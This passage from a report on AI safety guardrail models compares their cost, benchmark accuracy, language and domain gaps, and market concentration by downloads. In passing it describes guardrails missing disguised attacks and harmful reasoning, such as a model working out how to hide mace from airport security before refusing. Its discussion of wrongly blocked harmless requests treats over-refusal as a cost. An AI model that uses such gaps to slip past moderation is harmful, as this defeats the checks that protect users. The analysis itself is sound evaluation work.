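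Developers can keep the input check from adding delay by running it while the main model starts work, as Artificial Analysis points out. The delay from output checks is harder to avoid.

### The monthly bill for a hosted model

If the bookkeeping company's chatbot becomes popular and the company has to check a million messages of 500 tokens each month, that is 500 million input tokens a month.

Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b*, the product page for a hosted copy of Meta's older text-only guardrail, lists a price of $0.484 per million input tokens. At that price, a million checks of 500 input tokens each cost $242. Output adds almost nothing because the verdicts are short. The bill would be higher if Cloudflare also charged for the template that lists the categories.

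A developer who puts the policy in the prompt pays for it again on every call. Groq hosts *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, the smaller of OpenAI's two guardrail models, and the sample code on its page for the model sends the whole policy with each message. At 0.075 dollars per million input tokens, a million messages averaging 500 tokens would cost 37.50 dollars without a policy. A 1,000-token policy would triple that to 112.50 dollars, while a 500-token policy, which is within the range OpenAI recommends, would bring it to 75 dollars. Some hosts charge less for text that repeats from call to call. The model also writes out its reasoning, which would add 60 dollars at 200 tokens per verdict and 0.30 dollars per million output tokens.

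A cheaper option, Jev, appeared in September 2026. It is a hosted model from TypeSafe AI that answers questions about a text with scores instead of words (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). It costs 0.042 dollars per million input tokens, and output is free. Developers can use Jev as a guardrail, but it is a general classifier, and its low price doesn't show that it recognises harm well.

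| Service | Dollars per million input tokens | Monthly bill, messages only | Monthly bill with a 1,000-token policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0 | 0 | Fixed categories |
| Jev | 0.042 | 21.00 | 63.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, at an assumed price | 0.075 | 37.50 | 112.50, before output |
| Llama Guard 3 on Cloudflare | 0.484 | 242.00 | Fixed categories |

The oldest and least flexible paid model is the most expensive here, even more so than a reasoning model that processes a long policy each time. A developer who chose a fixed taxonomy to save money could pay more instead.

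Price is only one consideration. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails and says engineers must balance flexibility against reliability and portability. Red Hat has a commercial interest in that comparison because it develops and supports NeMo Guardrails with NVIDIA, and its OpenShift AI product deploys the framework at scale (Red Hat Developer, *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*, 2026).

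Checking the chatbot's answers as well as users' questions also raises the cost, because each answer check must repeat the question. If half of the million messages are answers, the total rises from 500 to 750 million tokens, which would cost 363 dollars on Cloudflare. Some guardrails can judge the question and answer in a single call, which avoids the repetition, but then the main model has already answered before anything is checked.

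Large companies cut the cost by using fast classifiers to select which messages go to a slower model, as OpenAI does in its own products. Pereira (2026), in *SafeChat*, explains how the delivery company DoorDash replaced a system that relied entirely on large language models with a similar two-stage design. The bookkeeping company has no internal classifiers, but it could use OpenAI's free service for the first stage. If that service flagged 65 of every 1,000 messages, sending only those to gpt-oss-safeguard with the 1,000-token policy would cost about $7 a month in input tokens. The second stage could dismiss false alarms, but it could not catch harmful messages that the first stage missed.

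### When a rented card becomes cheaper

A developer who rents a graphics card pays by the hour, however few messages arrive. With 730 hours in a month, the volume at which the card costs the same as a hosted service is

$$N = \frac{730 \times h \times 1{,}000{,}000}{t \times p}$$

where *h* is the hourly rent, *t* is the number of input tokens per message and *p* is the host's price per million input tokens.

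Rents vary a lot, so I assume a rent of 50 cents an hour, or 365 dollars a month. At that rent, the card becomes cheaper than Llama Guard 3 on Cloudflare at about 1.5 million messages a month, gpt-oss-safeguard with the long policy at about 3.2 million, and Jev with the same policy at about 5.8 million. Doubling the rent doubles all three figures. OpenAI's free service is cheaper than the card at any volume.

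One card could probably handle the company's traffic. A million messages a month is one every 2.6 seconds on average, while the 8-billion-parameter guardrails in Stepanov and Smechov's test handled more than 60 texts a second. Even on a much slower card, the company would be paying mostly for idle time. It would also need somebody to install updates and restart the server when it fails. If that takes eight hours a month at 60 dollars an hour, it costs 480 dollars, more than the card. For a company of this size, the better reasons to run its own guardrail are privacy and control over the model version.

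### Costs outside the price list

Reviewing flagged messages can cost far more than producing the flags. At 65 flags per 1,000 messages, a company that handles a million messages a month would get 65,000 flags. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 540 hours, more than three full-time jobs. The company could review a sample of 1,000 in a little over eight hours and let the chatbot refuse the rest automatically. But with the error rates in the earlier example, about 49,000 of the 65,000 flagged messages would be harmless, and the customers who sent them would get a refusal.

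tianpan.co's *The Guardrail Tax* (2026), an engineer's account of running such systems, calls wrongly blocked requests often the largest cost of all, and the hardest to measure. The worst failures its author had seen in live products came from output checks that refused harmless answers or flagged normal questions as attacks. Bookkeepers might lose a paying customer this way, and they would not see the loss on any host's invoice.

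Policy writing takes time too, and a policy written for one model may not fit another. Artificial Analysis had to write separate instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma because each requires a different format. The gpt-oss-safeguard instructions list nine kinds of violation and six worked examples, and are meant only for general use. A company that switches models to save 50 dollars a month could easily spend more than that rewriting its policy.

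The developer must then choose a threshold. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) shows Java developers how to run Shieldstral on their own machine and calibrate a threshold for each policy. Eisele writes that guardrails "quickly feel incomplete or fragile", and that developers without a guardrail that follows their own policy must accept more risk, build complex moderation code or frustrate users with blanket rules. Eisele and the other engineers cited here write publicly about guardrails, so they may well be more skilled than a typical small developer.

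Software can take over some of the tuning. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 48 combinations of prompts and filter settings on requests for malware, attempts to trick the model and harmless questions. An automated search reliably found the same best combinations in about an eighth of the time. But the search optimises only for the test questions. If none of them are about tax, it may choose a filter that blocks tax questions, such as ones about vans.

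The company should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the policy or the threshold. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026) shows how to run a guardrail against large public risk datasets from a developer's own machine. The computing for such a test is cheap. Artificial Analysis used 7,232 prompts. If each prompt had 500 tokens and was sent with the 1,000-token policy, the input would cost about 81 cents at the assumed price of 0.075 dollars per million tokens. Adding the company's own 12,500 labelled messages would cost another 1.41 dollars, but somebody would first have to spend 104 hours labelling them.

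## How well borrowed guardrails perform in controlled tests

Published scores for the same guardrail can differ widely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has an F1 score of 38 per cent in one comparison and 87 per cent in another, so a developer who read only one could think it was among the worst guardrails available or among the best. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the testers counted as harmful, so developers need to work out which test is closest to their own product.

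### Fourteen open models on 79,331 texts

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 downloadable models on 79,331 English texts from four public datasets. They kept only material in eight categories, including violence, threats, profanity and self-harm. About 55 per cent of the texts counted as harmful. They ranked the models by recall because they considered missing harmful content riskier than flagging something harmless. Seven of the 14 are shown here.

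| Model | Parameters (billions) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 | 84.0 | 68.8 | 46 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 31 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 8 | 68.8 | 76.8 | 25 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 45.5 | 82.2 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 33.3 | 78.5 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 24.9 | 80.7 | 7 |

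The last column follows from the recall and precision figures. (The paper's confusion matrices imply more false alarms for some models, including Llama Guard 4, so the true rates may be higher.)

Qwen3Guard had the highest recall of the 14 models, at 83.97 per cent, but it also flagged 46 per cent of the harmless texts. One of the two largest models missed two thirds of the harmful texts, and the other missed three quarters. A program that flagged every text would have ranked first with 100 per cent recall, and its F1 score of 70.7 per cent would have beaten eight of the 14 models.

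Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on how its answers are counted. The model can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe cuts recall to 46.75 per cent and drops the model to tenth place, but raises precision to 89.12 per cent and lowers the false positive rate to about 7 per cent. A developer who downloads Qwen3Guard has to make the same choice, probably in one line of code, and it changes the results more than switching between most of the models in the table.

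The labels are a bigger problem. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of fragments of web text, supplied 85 per cent of the texts and all of the harmless ones. These fragments were labelled harmful if Jigsaw's Perspective API scored them above 0.5, so most of the test measured how far each guardrail agreed with an older toxicity classifier. The scores also averaged each fragment with the text that followed it, but the guardrails received only the fragment, so some of the harm they were marked as missing may have been in the text that followed.

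The two large models did much better on requests for harmful help than on harmful web fragments. Llama Guard 4 caught 92 per cent of the requests from HarmBench and 93 per cent of those from StrongREJECT, both small sets, but only 22 per cent of the web fragments. The model gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81, 83 and 20 per cent respectively.

Llama Guard 4 caught 12 per cent of the profanity, which isn't among Meta's fourteen categories. NVIDIA's Nemotron guardrail, which has a category for it, caught 85 per cent. The bookkeeping company may not mind a shopkeeper swearing about her tax bill, in which case it is better off with a guardrail that rarely flags profanity. It would care far more about suicide and self-harm, but only 173 of the texts were about those. Qwen3Guard caught 97.7 per cent of these texts, Llama Guard 4 caught 81.5 per cent and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 61.3 per cent.

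Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be as misleading as recall. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated guardrails on the same items, half of them harmful. Two of the general-purpose models, Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini, were similarly accurate, at 82.7 and 84.7 per cent. Gemma flagged 27 per cent of harmless items and missed 7.5 per cent of harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 5.7 per cent of harmless items and missed 25 per cent of harmful ones. Because their errors differ so much, a shop assistant and a crisis helpline should not use the same one.

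### The publishers' own figures

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each prompt contained several policies and a model's answer counted as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger model managed this for 46.3 per cent of texts and the smaller for 43.6 per cent, against 52.2 per cent for Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI keeps for its own use. These scores look poor partly because the measure is strict. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 44 per cent of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so outsiders cannot convert its scores into accuracy on individual policies.

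On public data, the smaller model had an F1 score of 82.9 per cent on moderation examples that OpenAI released in 2022, and 79.9 per cent on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot. The general model it was made from, gpt-oss-20b, scored 78.7 and 75.9 per cent, so the safety training added about four points on each set. A developer who already runs a capable general model could get fairly close to these scores by giving it a good policy.

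Mistral AI's *Shieldstral* reports an average F1 of 84.9 per cent on text for the company's 3-billion-parameter model, level with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Harsh and colleagues had measured only 38.0 per cent for the OpenAI model. Mistral AI ran it at its highest reasoning setting and mostly on chatbot prompts and answers, whereas Harsh and colleagues used default settings and mostly web fragments. Either difference could lower the score, and the published results do not separate their effects.

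Mistral AI also tested how well models follow an unfamiliar policy. It devised a new taxonomy with 52 categories at its lowest level and had language models write pairs of texts on neighbouring subjects, such as assault and kidnapping. Both texts might be harmful, but only one violated the rule being tested. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b achieved an F1 score of 94.1 per cent and Shieldstral 91.3 per cent. Language models also checked the labels, so the test shows that Shieldstral draws distinctions much as other language models do. A company's own staff may draw them differently.

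Mistral AI merged three sets of weights to make the released version of Shieldstral. On the same validation items, its precision was 92.0 per cent, up from 75.9 for the intermediate version described earlier, and its recall was 85.7 per cent, down from 95.0.

Artificial Analysis notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guardrails, so each publisher chooses the test data and the settings for its rivals' models. Mistral AI scored Qwen3Guard with "controversial" counted as unsafe, then as safe, and averaged the results. This may be even-handed, but the average doesn't match any configuration a developer can run. Meta leaves competitors out of its model card for Llama Guard 4 because their models usually follow different safety policies. The omission is inconvenient for buyers, but it is easier to defend than a ranking that treats one company's policy as correct.

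Publishers can also dispute a test's labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on a family of small guardrails, gives an average F1 of 90.9 per cent across seven public tests for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. It also says that most of the harmful prompts the model seemed to miss had wrong labels. That is plausible, since publicly available safety data is noisy enough that Mistral AI had a language model discard training samples whose labels it disagreed with. But a publisher who rechecks only its own model's errors can only raise that model's score. A fair correction would also recheck the items the model got right, then rescore every rival on the corrected labels.

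### From test scores to live traffic

For English answers, Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4 gives a false positive rate of 11 per cent alongside the 69 per cent recall mentioned earlier. If the bookkeeping company's chatbot produces 100,000 answers and 1 per cent of them are harmful, the guardrail catches 690 of the 1,000 harmful answers and misses 310. It also flags 10,890 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 690 of its 11,580 flags are correct, a precision of about 6 per cent.

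In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a share π of harmful items,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The next table applies the formula to several published pairs of error rates, always with 1,000 harmful items in 100,000.

| Guardrail | Source of the error rates | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, English answers | Meta | 690 | 310 | 10,890 | 6.0 |
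| Llama Guard 4, answers in seven other languages | Meta | 430 | 570 | 2,970 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | Harsh and colleagues | 840 | 160 | 45,540 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as safe | Harsh and colleagues | 470 | 530 | 6,930 | 6.4 |
| HaloGuard 0.8B, prompts | *HaloGuard 1.0* | 905 | 95 | 4,257 | 17.5 |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models, but in every row more than four out of five flags are wrong. Llama Guard 4's false positive rate on English answers would have to fall from 11 per cent to about 0.7 per cent for half of its flags on those answers to be right.

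Llama Guard 4's precision is twice as high in the other languages as in English, but only because it flags so little there. It catches 43 per cent of harmful answers in those languages and wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless ones. A company that tracked only complaints from wrongly blocked customers might conclude that the filter worked better in French than in English.

Llama Guard 4's English precision depends on the share of answers that are harmful, which may not be 1 per cent. If the share were 7 per cent, about the proportion of ToxicChat prompts that are toxic, precision would be 32 per cent. If it were 0.1 per cent, which may be more realistic for a bookkeeping chatbot, precision would be 0.6 per cent. Meta's F1 of 61 per cent implies that roughly one in six of its test answers was harmful, although this is only approximate because Meta averaged its figures over 13 categories.

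The false positive rate may change too. Safety tests often include harmless items that resemble harmful ones, whereas most questions about VAT returns don't look harmful at all. The bookkeepers' own rate could therefore be well below 11 per cent. It could also be higher if they kept Meta's category for specialised advice, since their chatbot is meant to give financial advice. They can measure the rate by running the guardrail on a few thousand ordinary conversations and counting the flags.

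Confidence scores can help staff decide which verdicts to review, but the scores also need testing. Hu found that general-purpose models acting as moderators were on average 94 per cent confident but 74 per cent correct. When people reviewed the half of the verdicts with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the other half was 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent across all items when the models decided alone. Hu reports that dedicated guardrails were better calibrated, so the bookkeepers might gain more from those models' scores.

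### Other languages

Meta reported that Llama Guard 4's recall was four points higher than the older Llama Guard 3's in English, but two points lower on average across French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. A developer with French customers could therefore have ended up with a slightly worse filter by upgrading on the basis of the English figures. The average may also hide large differences between languages such as Spanish and Thai.

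Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guardrails on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Seventeen had a higher F1 on the Chinese prompts than on the English ones. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which scored 69.1 per cent in English and 57.4 per cent in Chinese, a language not among the seven that Meta lists as supported. The other 17 guardrails' higher scores do not prove that they understand Chinese better, because F1 also rises when a larger share of the items is harmful, and that share may have differed between the English and Chinese prompts.

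Arabic produced wider gaps. *SalamahBench* (2026) compared three guardrails with human labels on Arabic answers from language models. Qwen3Guard caught 89.0 per cent of the harmful answers overall. In the category of sexual content, it caught 88.9 per cent, Llama Guard 4 caught 31.1 and a model called PolyGuard caught 8.9. With only 45 harmful answers in that category the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Taking a majority vote of the three caught 37.8 per cent, because the two weaker models could outvote the better one. (Whether guardrails tend to miss the same items is a separate question.)

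Here too, accuracy was misleading. In the test of sex-related crimes, Llama Guard 4 classified 73.3 per cent of the answers correctly, but calling every answer safe would have scored 72.5 per cent, and the model caught only 12.1 per cent of the unsafe answers (its recall).

PolyGuard, a guardrail model trained for 17 languages, scored low in Arabic but not in every language. Its 8-billion-parameter version had the highest F1 on prompts in Wu and colleagues' test, at 90.6 per cent in English and 93.2 per cent in Chinese. A model's list of supported languages is a reason to test it in those languages, but it doesn't show how well the model performs in each one.

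OpenAI published results for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but they come from exam questions, which OpenAI says do not directly measure how well the model classifies content. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller model answered 81.9 per cent correctly in Spanish, 63.5 in Swahili and 52.6 in Yoruba. A model that does worse on exam questions in Yoruba than in Spanish is probably also less accurate when applying a policy to Yoruba messages, though the size of the drop could be quite different.

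### Finance, medicine and law

A message can be harmful in a way that only a specialist would notice. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations. A "haircut" is a reduction a lender makes to an asset's value to allow for risk. The request contains no violent or abusive words, but the answer could help mislead investors.

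Choi and colleagues, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, built a test of 2,275 such items: 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, write harmful prompts around them. Three other language models labelled the results. Several of the researchers with banking experience checked the financial items and agreed closely with the labels, but nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest.

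| Guardrail | F1 on financial prompts (%) | F1 on all prompts (%) | F1 on all answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 6.0 | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.4 | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 93.3 | 92.7 |

The hosted moderation services found almost nothing. They look for things like hate, violence and sexual content, so they let through a polite question about hiding losses. If the bookkeeping company relied on OpenAI's free service to choose which messages gpt-oss-safeguard judges, almost no fraud of this kind would reach the second model.

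ExpGuard, which Choi and colleagues trained themselves, ranked first. It had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test. When they removed the specialist training data, F1 on prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3 per cent, about level with WildGuard. On answers it fell only from 92.7 to 92.0, so most of ExpGuard's lead there must have come from something else, such as its larger collection of general examples. Choi and colleagues did not test Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard or Llama Guard 4, which are newer and may have narrowed the gap.

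Some of the labels are also debatable. The dataset labels as harmful a question about making a risk-free profit by placing opposing bets with different bookmakers, partly because many platforms forbid it. It gives the same label to a lawyer's request for ways to question potential jurors so as to exclude people with diverse viewpoints. A guardrail that allowed either question might be following a different policy from Choi and colleagues', and a company that gives legal or financial help would need to decide which policy it wanted.

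### Reasoning traces

Some main models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer who displays or stores this text may want to check it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model was asked how to hide mace from airport security. It described ways to do so in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. An output check that reads only the answer would pass this exchange.

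The researchers gave their prompts to four models and kept 5,000 complete sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three stronger language models labelled each part by majority vote, and people checked the cases where no model could quote valid evidence for its label. The 18 guardrails had an average F1 of 75.75 per cent on prompts, 70.53 on final answers and 66.31 on reasoning.

WildGuard was one of the better models on prompts, scoring 86.4 per cent, but fell to 59.6 on reasoning. Llama Guard 4 fell from 66.5 to 50.7, and gpt-oss-safeguard from 87.0 to 79.6. YuFeng-XGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guardrail that explains its verdicts, had the best result on reasoning, at 84.3 per cent. Two of the four models that produced the text had been edited to stop refusing requests, so a developer using an ordinary main model should see less harmful reasoning than this test contained.

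Wu and colleagues also tested whether guardrails could identify the right category of harm for a prompt. Among the models that output a category, gpt-oss-safeguard scored highest, with an F1 of 62.3 per cent, while NVIDIA's Nemotron guardrail scored 27.1 and PolyGuard's larger version 16.6. These figures suggest that the bookkeeping company should not rely on the category alone if it wants to send messages about suicide to an employee and automatically refuse messages about fraud. However, the models may have scored badly partly because their categories differ from the test's nine.

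### Rules outside the built-in taxonomy

The widest test of unfamiliar rules is *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a dataset that collects more than 150 real policies from eight areas, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. It is unrelated to the 17-language PolyGuard model, although its conference listing also spells the name *PolyGuard*.

Kang and colleagues extracted more than 1,000 rules from the policies. For each rule, they had language models write texts that broke it and harmless texts on the same subject, then tested 19 guardrails on these texts. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 83.5 per cent on cybersecurity, 58.5 on finance and 5.3 on rules from the European Union's AI Act, where it caught only 3.8 per cent of the violations. Meta's taxonomy covers hacking and fraud but has no category for some practices the Act bans, such as subliminal manipulation.

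A newer version of a guardrail model is not always better at applying a particular developer's rules. Llama Guard 2 scored 47.8 per cent on the AI Act, nine times as high as Llama Guard 4. But on Instagram's rules, the average F1 rose from 29.4 per cent for the first Llama Guard to 60.5 per cent for Llama Guard 4. A small developer cannot tell whether an upgrade will improve or worsen its results without running its own test.

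Differences between publishers are just as large. The smaller Granite Guardian, from IBM, scored 90.4 per cent on finance and 67.9 per cent on the AI Act, the best results in both. On this table alone, Granite Guardian should be the bookkeepers' choice over Llama Guard 4, even though it has a quarter as many parameters.

Kang and colleagues conclude that a larger guardrail is not necessarily better, as do Harsh and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between size and recall. One of Kang and colleagues' two examples is weak evidence for this. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version (48.5 against 42.3 per cent), but half the items were harmful and the smaller model's recall and precision were both close to 50 per cent in nearly every area, about the same as random guessing. In Wu and colleagues' test, the 8-billion version beat the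 smaller one by 25 points on prompts, and larger versions of Qwen3Guard, ShieldGemma and PolyGuard also beat the smallest ones. Size probably helps when the training data is the same, but it does not make up for rules that the publisher never trained the model on.

Models that take a policy in the prompt should suffer less from this mismatch, and Mistral AI's adaptability test supports that. However, the test used short, clear questions, while a company's real rules are often long and full of exceptions. Hu's results suggest the same difficulty for guardrails with fixed categories, since several missed more harm than general-purpose models did on items outside the guardrails' documented coverage.

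Deliberate attacks make all of these figures worse, since most guardrails miss far more when users disguise what they are asking for.

### Whether an imperfect guardrail beats none

A developer might reply that a filter with 69 per cent recall still stops 690 of every 1,000 harmful answers that would otherwise have reached users. *WildGuard*, the 2024 paper on Ai2's guardrail, offers some evidence for this. It reports that adding the model to a chatbot cut the success rate of attempts to trick the chatbot from 79.8 to 2.4 per cent. This is a large effect, but Ai2 measured it on its own model, and the figure covers only attacks. A chatbot that refused every message would reduce the rate to zero, so the figure should be read alongside the number of harmless requests that the same system refused.

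The reply also assumes that nothing else would have stopped the harm. Most main models refuse many dangerous requests. If 1,000 of the bookkeeping company's 100,000 messages asked for something harmful and the main model refused 950 of them, only 50 harmful answers would remain for the output check. At Meta's English error rates, Llama Guard 4 would catch about 35 of them and wrongly flag about 11,000 harmless answers, more than 300 for each harmful one it caught. It might catch fewer, because the requests that get past the main model could also be the hardest for the guardrail.

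Supporting the reply properly would require running the same product on the same conversations with and without the guardrail, then counting the harmful answers that reached users and the harmless ones that did not, including the main model's own refusals in both cases. The benchmarks described here score guardrails on separate texts, so they cannot provide this comparison. A small company could gather partial evidence by running the guardrail on live messages for a month without acting on its verdicts, then having staff read a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations.

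Whether the guardrail is accurate enough would also depend on what the company's code does with a flag. If a suicide flag only adds a helpline number below the chatbot's reply, a shopkeeper asking about her van is barely affected, and the company could accept a precision of 6 per cent or lower. If every flag blocks the reply, the same guardrail blocks replies to about one in nine harmless customers.

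## How concentrated the supply is, by downloads and by model ancestry

When thousands of small companies install the same guardrail model, its mistakes reach all their customers, and all of them have to adapt if the publisher changes or withdraws it. Economists measure how far a market depends on a few suppliers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

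The HHI is 1 if a single supplier has the whole market, and it approaches 0 if many suppliers each have a tiny share. Six publishers with a sixth of the market each give an HHI of 6 × 1/36, or 0.167. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the equivalent number of equal suppliers, in this case six. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so the HHI can show that a market is close to a monopoly even when it has many publishers. If one publisher has 90 per cent of a market and ten others have 1 per cent each, the HHI is 0.81, equivalent to about 1.2 equal suppliers.

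The result also depends on whether a supplier means a publisher or a base model. Suppose three of the six equal publishers made their guardrails from the same base model. Counted by base model, the market has one supplier with half the downloads and three with a sixth each. The HHI is then 1/4 + 3/36, or 0.333, equivalent to three equal suppliers. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 0.18 on this scale, so counting by base model would move the example across that line even though every developer still uses the same guardrail.

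### Concentration among open models in general

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. It covered the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, which together had 2.2 billion downloads. Some software keeps fetching old models automatically, which inflates their raw counts. To reduce this effect, the study counted at most one download per user per day, and its main comparisons excluded downloads of models more than a year old. Some analyses also credited each download of an adapted model to the developer of its base model.

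Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of cumulative downloads until late 2022. Their share then fell steeply, while the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 per cent to more than half. Longpre and colleagues list the ten leading developers' shares for models created in the year to August 2025. Those shares imply an HHI of about 0.05, the same as if about 20 developers had equal shares.

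The largest of those ten, with 16.4 per cent, was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other organisations' models for personal computers. Crediting its downloads to the companies that trained the models would remove the largest share and increase those of DeepSeek, Qwen and others, so the HHI could rise or fall.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found far more concentration in a narrower group of about 1,500 language models from leading developers. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads, compared with 71.2 million for eight other major developers combined. Qwen's share among the nine was 68 per cent, which puts the HHI between 0.48 and 0.57, equivalent to about two equal-sized suppliers. The release of Qwen3.5 that month may have inflated the figure, but Qwen already had 59 per cent in December 2025. The eight rivals named for December do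 not include Google, so a complete count would show somewhat less concentration.

The two studies' HHI figures differ about tenfold, mainly because the studies count different things. One covers every kind of model on the site and removes repeated downloads by the same user. The other covers mainstream language models, groups each developer's models together and counts every file request, except for some unusual spikes filtered out of the older data. Guardrail models are more like the models in the second study, since most of them began as language models.

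Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, models that people make by adapting someone else's. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent. A guardrail model is usually a derivative. If small publishers of guardrails choose base models as other developers do, about two in three new guardrails would now start from Qwen. But most derivatives have nothing to do with safety, and guardrail makers may have other preferences.

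Companies depend on one another for chips and data as well as models. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model developers and searched Google month by month for news, press releases and company blogs about them. They then used a language model to extract relationships, such as one company supplying another, from more than 13,000 documents. The network links about 9,700 organisations.

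A network like this can reveal chokepoints, where many organisations depend on one supplier. But counting links doesn't measure concentration of revenue or use, because a pilot project can count as much as a contract worth billions. The method also favours relationships that somebody announced. Neither side announces it when the bookkeeping company downloads a free guardrail, so this kind of dependence hardly appears in the data. The main publishers of guardrail models (Alibaba, Ai2, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral AI, NVIDIA and OpenAI) are all among the 36 developers that Cen and colleagues started from, so guardrails come mostly from companies and institutes whose main work in AI is something else.

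### Monthly downloads of seven guardrails

Hugging Face shows each model's downloads for the previous month on its page. The next table lists counts from 2026 for seven guardrails from four publishers. The guardrails include NVIDIA's *Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2*, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and *Nemotron-3-Content-Safety*, built on Google's Gemma 3. The counts for the Gemma-based model and for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* come from mirrors of Hugging Face.

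| Model | Publisher | Base model | Downloads in a month | Date of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3 0.6B | 1,334,225 | 11 June |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 Scout | 76,428 | 2 May |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b | 59,013 | 1 June |
| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | NVIDIA | Gemma 3 4B | 17,211 | 26 May |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B | Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3 4B | 11,613 | 3 March |
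| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 5,595 | 24 August |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,563 | 17 April |

The seven models had 1,505,648 downloads between them, and the smallest Qwen3Guard accounted for 89 per cent. Because the counts come from different months, the shares are approximate. The HHI by publisher is

$$0.894^2 + 0.051^2 + 0.043^2 + 0.012^2 \approx 0.80$$

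which is equivalent to about 1.2 suppliers. Grouping the models by base family instead, with all versions of Llama together and so on, also gives 0.80. In this sample only NVIDIA builds on other companies' models, and its two guardrails have just over 1 per cent of the downloads.

The HHI therefore depends largely on the download count of the smallest Qwen3Guard. If 90 per cent of those downloads came from automated systems and the other models' counts were genuine, the HHI would drop to 0.34. The next table shows this case and two others, one of which adds Prompt Guard, a small Meta model that detects attempts to manipulate an AI system but does not judge content against a list of harms. The record for *Prompt-Guard-86M* listed 4,494,080 downloads in September 2026. It does not give the period covered, but Hugging Face normally counts the last 30 days.

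| Models counted | HHI by publisher | Equal publishers | HHI by base family | Equal families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| All seven, minus 90% of the largest count | 0.34 | 3.0 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Six, without Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| All seven and Prompt Guard | 0.63 | 1.6 | 0.61 | 1.6 |

Counting Prompt Guard as a guardrail makes Meta the largest publisher, with 76 per cent, and cuts Alibaba's share from 89 to 22 per cent. Someone could therefore make either Meta or Alibaba, a Chinese company, appear to dominate the supply by choosing whether to count it. This report excludes Prompt Guard because it detects attacks and cannot do the job of a harm classifier, but many small developers install both kinds of model and may not care about the distinction.

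### What download counts miss

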